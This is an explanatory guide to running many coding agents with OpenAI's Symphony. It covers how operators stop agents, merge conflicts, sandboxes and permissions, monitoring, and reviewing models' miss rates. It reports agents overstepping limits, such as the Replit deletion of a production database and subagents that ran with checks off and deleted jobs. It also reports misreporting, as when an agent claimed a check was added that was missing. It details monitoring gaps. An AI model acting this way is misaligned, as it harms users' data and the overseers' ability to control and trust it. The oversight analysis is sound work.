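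### Stopping an agent by moving its ticket

People can write on the board too, and this is the normal way to stop an agent. What happens depends on the ticket's new status:

| What the orchestrator finds | What happens to the agent | What happens to the workspace |
| :- | :- | :- |
| An active status, such as "In Progress" | It keeps working | It stays |
| A terminal status, such as "Done" or "Cancelled" | Symphony stops it | Symphony deletes it |
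| Any other status, such as "Backlog" or "Human Review" | Symphony stops it | It stays |
| No answer, because the check failed | It keeps working until at least the next pass | It stays |

If Amelia sees an agent doing something odd, moving its ticket to "Backlog" is usually better than moving it to "Cancelled". Both stop the agent equally quickly, but "Cancelled" also deletes any work the agent hasn't sent elsewhere, including the files she would need to find out what it was doing.

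Stopping an agent isn't instant because the next pass may be almost 30 seconds away, and the agent can run many commands in that time. The dashboard in the specification can trigger a pass immediately, but it has no button for stopping a single agent.

The last row of the table covers a tracker failure. If Linear is down, Symphony can't tell whether anyone has moved a ticket, and it leaves the agents running so that a short outage doesn't destroy hours of work. The specification's sample algorithm checks again at the end of each turn and ends the session if that check fails. An agent could therefore keep working through an outage for up to an hour, the limit for one turn. During that time, moving the ticket has no effect, so the operator has to stop the agent's process directly.

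Deleting a ticket may not stop its agent. In the sample algorithm, the orchestrator processes only the tickets that Linear returns and ignores any that are missing. The check at the end of each turn then uses the missing ticket's last known status, which was active. If Linear no longer returns the deleted ticket, the agent can use up all its remaining turns. An operator who builds a version from the specification should test this case before relying on it.

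Symphony also deletes the workspace directories of all tickets in a terminal status when it starts up. Copying a finished ticket's directory before restarting Symphony keeps the files available for investigation.

### What went badly at OpenAI

Kotliarskyi and colleagues report a 500% increase in merged pull requests on some teams, but they don't say how often agents missed the goal once engineers could no longer steer them during a task.

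Steering an agent while it works is difficult under the published rules. If Amelia rewrites the description of ABC-123 while an agent is working on it, Symphony updates its own copy of the ticket, but the agent's next turn begins with only the short instruction to continue. The agent sees her new text only if it rereads the ticket. At least one public copy of the Elixir program passes new ticket comments to the agent between turns, which would let her correct the agent without starting over.

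When a result missed the goal, OpenAI's engineers tried to add what the agent had lacked to the harness, so that later agents would have it too, instead of fixing the code by hand. Over time, they enabled agents to test the whole product and operate the app in a browser, and they improved the documentation. This preparation takes a lot of work, and a team that installs Symphony without it will probably get worse results than OpenAI's. The engineers still use interactive sessions instead of Symphony for ambiguous problems and work that needs strong judgment.

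In early versions of Symphony, OpenAI's engineers treated each agent as one fixed step in a process. Codex only wrote the code, while the surrounding program committed the changes and ran the tests in a fixed order, according to the Chinese version of OpenAI's announcement (the English version omits this). The engineers found this too limiting, because Codex could also open several pull requests for one ticket, read reviewers' comments and respond to them. They gave it the tools for this and began assigning objectives instead of prescribing each step.

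The change made the agents more useful, but it removed the guarantee that the tests would run every time. Running them used to be a program's job and is now an instruction in the agents' prompt, which an agent may skip. A team can restore the guarantee by having its code host run the tests on every pull request and block the merge if they fail. Symphony's end-of-session script is the wrong place for this check, because if the script fails, Symphony records the failure and carries on.

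## Deciding how many agents to run and keeping them from colliding

An operator with fifty separate tickets can give each one its own agent. This costs about the same in total as running the agents one after another, and the work finishes sooner. The limits on running more agents at once are how often their changes collide and how quickly people can review them. Putting several agents on one ticket adds to the cost, because the operator also pays for the agents to divide the job and fit the pieces back together.

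### Several agents on one job

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single Codex agent with a main agent that could run up to 20 subagents at once. Each task was to build a whole program or library, and 30 tasks were drawn at random from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent builds a Python library from a written description, and in ProgramBench, it rebuilds a working program without seeing the source code. The score was the share of hidden tests that the finished code passed. The main agent could choose to work alone, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it delegated in every run, typically to seven to ten subagents.

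| Job and model | One agent | With subagents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7%, $3.02 | 70.6%, $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2%, $5.69 | 77.4%, $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5%, $5.50 | 84.2%, $14.30 |

The gain is small compared with the noise, since two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points. At equal spending, the single agent matched or beat the team. Subagents didn't reliably save time either. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they cut the average time for a library from 27 minutes to 19, but a program took about 40 minutes with or without them. A smaller test with Claude Code and Opus 5.5 gave a similar result on ProgramBench, where subagents added 4.7 points at 3.1 times the cost, but showed no gain on NL2Repo.

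Subagents helped more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, partly because a single agent tended to stop too early. On atlas, a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, compared with 77% with subagents. Lyu and colleagues then added one sentence to the single agent's instructions, telling it to try out the original program's whole interface before writing any code and to check every recorded result before finishing. Its score on atlas rose to 75%. Across the hard tasks, the added sentence raised scores by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, while subagents raised scores by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost.

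With GPT-6.1 Sol, the sentence no longer helped and the gain from subagents on hard tasks fell to 2.8 points, probably because the newer model already checked more of its own work. The trick also requires a program to compare against, which most projects lack. On four NL2Repo tasks, telling the agent to check every example in the description lowered its score.

Starting a new session is another cheap way to help a long job. Lyu and colleagues took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued it both in the same conversation and in a new session with no conversation history. The new session was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, though the old one usually caught up later. Restarting with subagents gained no more than restarting without them for the same money.

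*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, using a lead agent that handed work to as many as five workers. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent told to plan, write and verify scored 57.7 out of 100 at $0.38 per task. A team with similar instructions scored 63.1 at $2.29 per task. The team took nearly four times as long because the lead waited while its workers ran.

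A single agent with good instructions scored higher than a team and cost less than half as much. The team, whose lead had only minimal instructions and kept working alongside its workers, scored 55.9 at a cost of $0.91.

The workers' role also mattered. When they only explored the original program and the lead wrote and tested the code itself, the team scored 63.4 for $1.12, about half the cost of using workers throughout. With sixteen cheap models as explorers, a strong lead came within 1.4 points of a team made up entirely of strong models, at 70% lower cost. When cheap models wrote code, the team scored lower than the lead working alone.

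Adding more writers stopped helping beyond four. With more writers, each got a smaller piece of the program, but the lead didn't do more final checking. After the last report came in, the lead ran the original program five or six times, whether it was combining two pieces or sixteen.

The two studies probably found gains of different sizes because their single agents worked for such different lengths of time and at different effort settings. In the study by Samway and colleagues, single agents worked for about two minutes at medium reasoning effort. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, they worked for about 40 minutes at a much higher setting, which left less for a team to add. The studies also differ on how task difficulty affects the gain. Samway and colleagues saw the largest gains on easy tasks, so difficulty alone is a poor guide to which tickets to assign to a team.

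Whether a job splits naturally may be a better guide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with similar step budgets. On financial research, where agents can look into news and company filings separately, a lead agent with workers improved the result by 80.8%. On a Minecraft planning task, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. A single agent could craft an item in three steps. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

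On real bug reports from GitHub, all four team designs scored 2% to 15% below a single agent. Each combination covered only 20 bugs, so the smaller differences could be chance. The models date from 2025, and single agents have improved since then. But Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop improving results once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

Kim and colleagues also cite a figure from Anthropic that agents use 15 times more tokens. That figure comes from a system for research, and Anthropic notes that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. The measured range of roughly three to seven times the cost of one agent is a better basis for a coding team's budget.

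A single agent can also get by with very little supporting code. Barbaste and colleagues point to Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of about 100 lines that can't start other agents. Its reported scores on a standard bug-fixing benchmark are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times larger, though the scores come from different models and dates.

For one ticket, it makes sense to start with one agent that has clear instructions to check its work, and to start a fresh session if progress stalls. If the agent mainly lacks information about the code, a few cheap agents to explore it are worth trying next. Having several agents write code at once should be the last option, for when someone can say in advance where one piece of the work ends and the next begins.

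### Agents that have to agree with each other

A lead can at least settle disagreements. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents without a lead. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code, working in its own copy, and the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two changes and ran the tests for both features.

The 652 tasks all involved features that were compatible but affected related code. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of them, about half the rate of one agent that built both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

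The agents used up to a fifth of their steps for messages, which reduced conflicts between edits, especially when an agent sent its plan in the first turn, but didn't raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly but failed because neither agent had mentioned the values their code should use. In another pair, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on this but couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code, and the check was missing after the merge.

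Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warns that a planned edit will cause a merge conflict. The other replies that it will add the complete section anyway, including the first agent's part.

These models are also from 2025, and the researchers picked features that were likely to conflict, so the 25% figure doesn't predict results on ordinary tickets. Newer models don't seem to gain much from messaging each other either. When Samway and colleagues let running agents do so, GPT-5.6 Sol teams scored about the same as before, and teams of the cheapest model lost 4.4 to 7.1 points. If two tickets depend on a shared decision, an operator should make that decision and write it in both tickets. Agents that report a finished change to each other should include the changed lines so that the other agent can check the report.

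### What the large demonstrations show

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents at Anthropic write a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and it lasted two weeks according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). The result has 100,000 lines and can build the Linux operating system's kernel for three processor families. It still lacks a 16-bit x86 compiler, one of several limitations that Carlini couldn't fix.

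The job suited a team of agents unusually well because they could compare their work with GCC, an established compiler. To test whether using 16 agents was worthwhile, someone would have to give a single agent the same $20,000 to spend on the job.

Anthropic's other showcase project, the rewrite of Bun from Zig to Rust, similarly relied on existing tests. Its high pass rate is strong evidence about the behaviour those tests cover, but provides little evidence about other behaviour or how many agents the job needed.

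Agents can go wrong even when their work is checked almost perfectly. In a physics project described in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026), a team of agents wrote about 227,000 lines of mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every proof. The work cost $20,206. Early on, the agents added an assumption that made the main theorem easier to prove. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid, but the theorem covered a much smaller class of cases than the physicists had intended.

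A Lean check can't catch that kind of mistake. The physicists had to point out such errors themselves, after reviewing an outline of the work in ordinary mathematical language six times. Many later results already depended on the extra assumption, so removing it meant reorganizing much of the work. An operator with many agents also has reason to read the plan early, because the agents can build a lot on a misunderstanding in one night.

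### From 45 possible conflicts to 4,950

Every new agent can collide with every agent already at work. Among *n* agents there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs, since each agent can pair with *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and 100 agents make 4,950.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* measured how often two agent pull requests conflict when both are open at the same time. Its researchers selected one such pair from each of 747 repositories and could still test merging 716 of the pairs. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs written by the same product, such as Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs written by two different products.

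If 19.8% of pairs conflict, ten agents would produce about nine conflicting pairs and 100 agents about 980. This is only a rough illustration, because the rate comes from one pair per repository. The number of conflicting pairs also overstates the repair work, because changes merge one at a time and at most 99 of the 100 agents would have to adapt their work to changes that merged earlier.

Assigning agents to sets of files that don't overlap removes most of these pairs. Suppose the operator of 100 agents divides the code into ten areas and assigns ten agents to each. Only agents in the same area can now edit the same file, which leaves 10 × 45 = 450 pairs, a reduction of 91%. The conflict rate within an area may be higher than before, since those agents work on related code. If every agent has its own files, no two agents can edit the same one.

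Amelia's date library job already works this way. Her 20 tickets for converting files make 190 pairs of agents, but each ticket covers a different ten files. She also has separate tickets for installing the new library and removing the old one, because otherwise all 20 agents might edit the file that lists the project's libraries. In the GitHub study, 19.2% of the conflicting pairs clashed over such a file.

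Disjoint files prevent only one kind of collision:

| Collision | Example | Remedies |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Two agents edit the same lines | Both change the retry limit | Disjoint file sets, or a lock on the file |
| Changes merge cleanly but fail together | One agent renames a function that another agent's new code calls | A dependency graph, and a merge queue that tests the combined code |
| Two agents do the same work | Both write a function for converting time zones | One claimed ticket per task, and a separate first ticket for shared code |
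| Agents need the same machine or service | Two test runs change one database | A separate copy for each agent, or a lock |

### Edits to the same lines

A separate workspace only postpones a conflict until the merge. Git, the version-control program that most teams use, then stops until someone resolves the conflict.

Sometimes the decision is about a whole file rather than particular lines. In the GitHub study, 26.8% of the conflicted files had been edited by one agent and deleted by another. Another 15.1% had been created by both agents under the same name with different contents. An agent can't resolve these conflicts by combining the text, because it first has to know whether the file should exist.

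A change can also conflict with the main code, which keeps changing while the agent works. In *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset by Ogenrwot and Businge, 27.67% of agent pull requests conflict in this way, and larger ones conflict more often. Small tickets whose changes merge soon after the agent finishes are therefore safer than one large ticket that stays open for a week.

Locks prevent conflicts between agents. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claim a file before they edit it and tell the others what they intend to do. The main set of runs had no semantic conflicts (changes that merge cleanly but contradict each other). The paper gives a 5–10% rate for an earlier system that let agents type in the same file at once. The file claims are advisory, so an agent could ignore one.

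*AgentRoom* also lists Cursor's editor and Claude Code's agent teams among the products that use file claims. But teammates in Claude Code claim tasks rather than files. An operator who relies on file locks should test them.

Locks can also cancel the benefit of running agents in parallel. If ten agents each lock the same settings file for a 30-minute task, the last one waits four and a half hours, and the job takes as long as it would with one agent. An agent that crashes while holding the lock makes the others wait longer. Locking a file only during the edit and making locks expire can shorten these waits. If every task needs the same file, a single agent should make all the changes to it.

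### Changes that merge cleanly but fail together

Git compares text, so it can't detect that two changes contradict each other. Sometimes the combined program won't build, for instance because one agent made a function require an extra input and another agent's new code calls it the old way. Such failures are easy to find, but contradictions are harder to find when the program builds and runs but gives wrong answers.

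*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores prices in a database. One agent speeds it up by keeping recent prices in memory, and changes the existing update function to clear a price from memory whenever that price changes. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once. This function writes straight to the database without clearing the old prices from memory. Each change works alone, and Git merges them without a conflict. But if a customer looks up a price of 100 and the new function then lowers it to 80, the next lookup still returns 100.

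Xia and colleagues measured how common this is by taking 417 pairs of merged pull requests from Django, a framework for building websites, and having agents redo both tasks separately. Only one of 834 runs produced a failure that neither change caused alone. They then constructed tasks in which one change altered a function that the other agent had to use, and 97% of the runs failed. When the agent received an accurate description of the other change, 82% of the runs succeeded.

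The true rate for parallel agents is somewhere between 1 in 834 and 97%. The Django changes had been through review, which may already have made them compatible, and the constructed tasks were meant to break. The result for the descriptions is more useful because it shows that most of these failures came from missing information. A dependency graph, such as the blocking links between Symphony's tickets, can supply that information by holding an agent back until the code it needs is in place. This delays work, so it makes sense to add a dependency only where one task changes something the other uses.

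Fu and colleagues argue that agents can share files without sharing the assumptions behind them. They propose that agents declare what they read, changed and assumed with every action. Until harnesses support this, operators can ask agents to list their assumptions in the pull request.

A merge queue catches some of the failures that remain. It takes approved changes in order, combines each with the latest main code and any changes ahead of it, and merges it only if the result passes the tests. This can also catch failures that appear only when three or more changes are combined, which testing in pairs would miss.

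The queue can only run tests that exist, though. In the price example, the first agent had no reason to test a bulk update, and the second had no reason to look up a price beforehand. Lyu and colleagues found the same gap in testing when an agent combined its subagents' work. On one task, the main agent added a check that accidentally rejected any program with an import line. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and missed the mistake. A person or a separate agent should write tests that check how different agents' changes work together.

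Some agent also has to be responsible for the code that connects the parts. In another run by Lyu and colleagues, the main agent wrote the core of a programming language and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent was assigned to provide that access. This gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the single agent's version passed and this one failed.

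The queue also limits how many agents are worth running. If the tests take 30 minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge 48 changes a day. A hundred agents that each finish one ticket a day would add 52 changes to the backlog daily. Testing several changes together raises the limit, but when a batch fails, the queue has to split it to find the change that caused the failure. Before adding agents, an operator should measure how many changes the queue can merge in a day.

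### Duplicated work and shared machines

Even when every ticket has only one agent, two tickets can include the same work. In the date library job, all 20 agents may discover that they need a function for records without a time zone, and each may write its own. Assigning the agents separate files makes this harder to notice because Git reports no conflict. Each function also passes its own tests. The team ends up with 20 versions that may handle daylight saving time differently. Amelia could avoid this by adding a ticket for the shared function and making the other 20 tickets wait for it.

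Agents can also interfere with each other without touching the same code. If two of them run their tests against the same database, the first may delete records the second is about to count. The second agent then gets a failure unrelated to its change, and may try to fix code that was correct. Separate workspaces don't prevent this if both connect to the same database.

The best remedy is a temporary database for each agent, which most teams can create with a script. Some resources are impractical to copy, such as a phone for testing an app or an outside service that limits requests. Locks work better for these than for files, because a test run usually needs the device for only minutes and the agent can write code while it waits. The test script should take and release the lock, because an agent may fail to do so.

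## Setting permissions, approvals and ways to stop

Two agents that share a test database can spoil each other's results. An agent with access to the production database can damage customers' real records with one mistaken command. Before starting any agents, an operator has to decide what they can access, which actions need approval and who gives it, what should raise an alarm, and how to stop a run.

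### What an agent can reach

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even when nobody is watching. Approval settings determine when the agent may go beyond those limits and who has to agree. OpenAI (2026) has published the settings it uses for Codex inside the company:

- **Files:** Codex can either only read files or also change those in chosen directories. Administrators enforce this, and engineers can't override it.
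- **Network:** Codex can connect to a list of approved domains. It can't connect to blocked ones, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and it needs approval for unfamiliar ones.
- **Credentials:** Codex keeps its logins in the operating system's secure storage and accepts only accounts from OpenAI's company workspace.
- **Commands:** Some harmless commands can run outside the sandbox without approval. For a cluster, which is a group of computers that share work, OpenAI's example allows commands that show its state but none that change it.

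A fleet of agents needs tighter limits than a single agent working for one engineer. OpenAI's example makes the engineer's whole development folder writable. If fifty agents had their workspaces in that folder, each could change the others' files, so an operator should let each agent write only to its own workspace.

Storing a credential safely doesn't limit what an agent can do with it. If Symphony's Linear token can delete tickets, so can every agent, because the tool that Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe sends whatever request an agent writes. A credential with only the permissions the job needs is a better protection. For Amelia's import tickets, the agents would get a password for a test database but not for the production one.

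Users often loosen the limits on commands to avoid approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is close to allowing everything, because a program can delete files itself. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends narrow rules, such as one that allows only a project's test command. Even a test command runs code that the agent may have just written, so tests should run inside the sandbox where possible.

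### Symphony leaves approval to the implementer

Symphony's specification calls for implementers to document the approval and sandbox policy they choose. It also requires that a request for approval or human input not leave a run waiting forever. An implementation can grant the request, pass it to a person, settle it by some other rule or fail the run.

The example for a trusted environment approves all commands and file changes automatically. If the agent needs an answer from a person, the run fails.

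The argument for this is that nobody is there to answer. An agent that asks for permission at 2 a.m. and waits until morning occupies one of Symphony's ten default slots the whole time, and ten such agents stop all work on the board. The stall limit would probably end each session after five minutes, but a new agent would then start on the same ticket and might ask the same question. An operator who wants to give people more than about five minutes to answer has to pause that timer during the wait.

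However, approving every request removes much of the sandbox's protection, because Codex mostly asks for approval when an action would go beyond the sandbox. Treating questions as failures also wastes money, because Symphony retries failed runs and the team pays again for the work leading up to the question. An agent told never to ask has to guess, as with Amelia's skipped records.

To keep unattended runs from hanging on approval requests, the implementation could refuse them automatically instead of approving them all, and let the agent continue inside the sandbox. Symphony already handles requests for unsupported tools in a similar way, by returning an error and letting the session continue.

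The workflow file could include an instruction for the agent to write any questions on the ticket and move it to a status such as "Needs Answer". Since that status isn't active, Symphony would stop the agent and keep its workspace. Amelia could answer in the morning and move the ticket back. She should answer in the ticket's description, because Symphony can include the description in the next agent's prompt but doesn't fetch the comments.

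### How carefully people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Someone overseeing 50 agents that each ask once an hour would see that many prompts in the first hour.

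The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its product. Even so, the difference is very large. Auto mode, in which another model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so adding an ordinary human reviewer would have helped little.

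People review plans more closely. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, perhaps because a plan describes the whole job and comes up less often. An operator with limited time should use it to review plans and a few high-stakes actions.

Claude Code's agent teams skip this review of plans. According to Anthropic, a teammate that starts while the lead is in plan mode can only read until its plan is ready. It then sends the plan to the lead's session, where Claude Code approves it immediately without the lead reviewing it. The user still gets permission prompts for the teammate's edits and commands, unless the lead is running with permission checks turned off. In that case the teammate's checks are off too, and it can carry out its plan without those prompts. A user who wants to judge the plan can ask for it in the main session before any teammate starts.

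### Approval by another model

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a second model that approves or refuses actions in the person's place. The two systems check different things:

| | Codex auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
| :- | :- | :- |
| What the model checks | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval | Shell commands, web requests, new subagents and edits outside the project |
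| What needs no check | Anything the sandbox and tool rules allow | Reading files, editing files in the project, and actions that narrow user rules allow |
| What the model sees | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls |
| What happens after repeated refusals | Codex interrupts the turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Claude Code asks a person after 3 in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if it is unattended |

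*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Because the reviewer checks only actions that the sandbox doesn't already allow, its usefulness depends on where the sandbox's limits are set.

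Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check. A model quickly flags anything suspicious, then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions. Its input excludes the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, and the results of tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions from a web page. The disadvantage is that the model can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a particular job, the model may be unable to distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up.

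The published error rates vary widely. Most come from the vendors' own tests, but Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a separate stress test.

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the reviewer | Auto mode | 7% |
| Synthetic cases of agents doing more than the user wanted | Auto-review | 9.7% |
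| Dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | Auto mode | 11% |
| 52 real cases of agents doing more than the user wanted | Auto mode, earlier version | 17% |
| 128 scenarios in which the agent's permission was ambiguous | Auto mode | 81% |

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The last test was designed to be hard, and many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. Such an edit can still affect production if the file controls how the team's software runs.

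Ambiguous permission was also the main problem in the 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

This matters for orchestration because the ticket may be the reviewing model's only information about what the user wants. A ticket should therefore name anything the agent is allowed to delete. Tickets filed by agents create another problem. When a lead agent in Claude Code delegates a task, auto mode checks the task first, because the subagent would otherwise treat it as a request from the user. Symphony's scheduler has no such check, so if one agent files a ticket to delete some old tables and another picks it up, the reviewing model may treat the ticket as a person's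 request.

The limit on refusals also works less well in Symphony. When Codex interrupts a turn, Symphony treats the run as failed and starts another agent, whose refusal count begins at zero. An operator should arrange for the ticket to move to an inactive status after repeated refusals.

Reviewing models let agents work longer without interruption. Trębacz and colleagues report that auto-review stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual approval, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. For routine work in a good sandbox, a reviewing model is probably safer than a person clicking through prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

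An operator can start with more human review and reduce it gradually. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes a team that began by reviewing every decision its agents made and marking the ones that needed a person. The agents then learned to bring such decisions to people. After repeated successes, Anthropic's teams give agents more freedom on one type of task at a time, and they retest tasks when the model changes.

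### What raises an alarm

Approval checks cover one action at a time, usually before it happens. Monitoring can cover everything an agent has done and detect when a series of acceptable steps is leading toward a result the user wouldn't want.

OpenAI first uses ordinary security software to monitor its engineers' everyday use of Codex. When that software reports something unusual on an engineer's computer, an AI agent reads the original request to Codex, the tool calls and their results, the approvals and any blocked connections. It passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something serious.

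OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more active monitor for a model that works on tasks for hours or days. The monitor reads the whole session as it develops and can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions when OpenAI replayed earlier problems.

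OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low-severity. One was a command that would have ended every process the agent was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. An operator should rank such an alert by the damage the command could have done, because a similar command may run next time.

The most intensive monitoring system covers OpenAI's training and evaluation runs that use tools, and all tool use by its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators, which read the agent's actions and available reasoning. A likely breach of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams. They must pause the activity if they can't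 rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

Anthropic reviews much of its internal traffic after the fact, and only samples some kinds of it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor checks 25% of the potentially harmful tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. A second stage removes false alarms, and researchers read the remaining sessions, about 50 a week.

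A 0.2% sample will usually miss a short incident. If each request has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, the chance of checking at least one of *k* requests is

1 − 0.998^*k*

An incident would have to involve about 350 requests for this chance to reach 50%. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a January incident that a later search of the stored transcripts found only in August. Sampling can help an operator estimate how often something goes wrong, but the operator can't rely on it to stop an agent in time.

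Operators can rank alerts in a similar way, even though most can't inspect a model's internal activity. An attempt to use a production credential should page someone who can stop the agent. Repeated refusals could pause the ticket until working hours, and a single refusal may only need a log entry. The operator should name someone to respond to each kind of alert and make sure they have the access to act.

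### Ways to stop

The available stops differ in how many agents they affect and how quickly they work.

| Stop | What it reaches | Delay | Main weakness |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Interrupt the turn | One agent's current work | Almost none | The session stays open, and an orchestrator may restart the work |
| Ask the agent to shut down | One teammate in a Claude Code team | Until its current request or tool call ends | The teammate can decline |
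| Kill the process | One agent and anything running inside its process | Almost none | Symphony starts a replacement after about ten seconds |
| Change the ticket | The agent working on that ticket | Up to about 30 seconds, or longer if the tracker is down | It depends on reconciliation, the orchestrator's regular check of the board |
| Revoke a credential | Every agent that uses it | Until the service rejects the credential | The agents keep running, and other work may stop too |
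| Halt a class of work | Every run of that kind | Depends on what the operator has prepared | It stops useful work as well |

In a Claude Code team, the shutdown request suits a teammate that has finished its work. If a teammate is doing damage, the user should select it and press "x" to stop it, or open its transcript and press Escape to interrupt its turn. In Symphony, the operator should change the ticket first, then kill the process.

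Which credential is revoked also matters. Revoking Symphony's Linear key works much like an outage at Linear. No new agents start, but moving a ticket no longer stops its agent. Revoking the key the agents use to reach the model stops them at their next request, although a command already in progress may finish. If the concern is one database, revoking access to it is quicker and lets the other work continue.

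Being able to revoke a credential quickly is little help if nobody notices its misuse. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to some of its models. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the key had worked for about two weeks.

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other work case by case. A significant number of jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

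Symphony has no button for this, but an operator can get a similar effect by replacing the workflow file's list of active statuses with a status that no ticket has. The next pass should then stop every agent and keep the workspaces. This is worth testing before an emergency, since many teams run their own version of Symphony.

### Two deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported on X that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database. He had told the agent not to make any changes, but it still had access to the live data. Replit's chief executive said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. With that separation, the agent's command would have reached only test data. Lemkin eventually recovered his data by rolling the database back to an earlier state.

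The same kind of mistake happened in a fleet of agents at Anthropic, although it destroyed computing jobs rather than production data. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started subagents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because the monitoring didn't cover those agents.

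Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping the checks. A reviewing model might then have caught the deletion. In another session at Anthropic, auto mode blocked Claude from ending processes across about 2,000 pods, small units of work on a cluster, and from deleting hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs. But the reviewer could also have missed the deletion in the first session, since an agent cleaning up its own jobs looks harmless. The most reliable protection would have been a credential that let each agent delete only the jobs it had started.

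## Reviewing more code than people can read

Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose 500% on some OpenAI teams in their first three weeks with Symphony. With that increase, a team that used to merge 20 pull requests a week would merge 120.

The figure counts changes that reached the main code but doesn't measure how useful they were or how many had defects. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't name the teams or give numbers for the other teams, and they had no comparison group working without Symphony over the same weeks. The count can also rise without more work getting done, because an agent may split one ticket into several pull requests. But it leaves out some of the reviewing, because engineers began filing speculative tickets and keeping only the promising results, and someone had to look at the discarded ones too.

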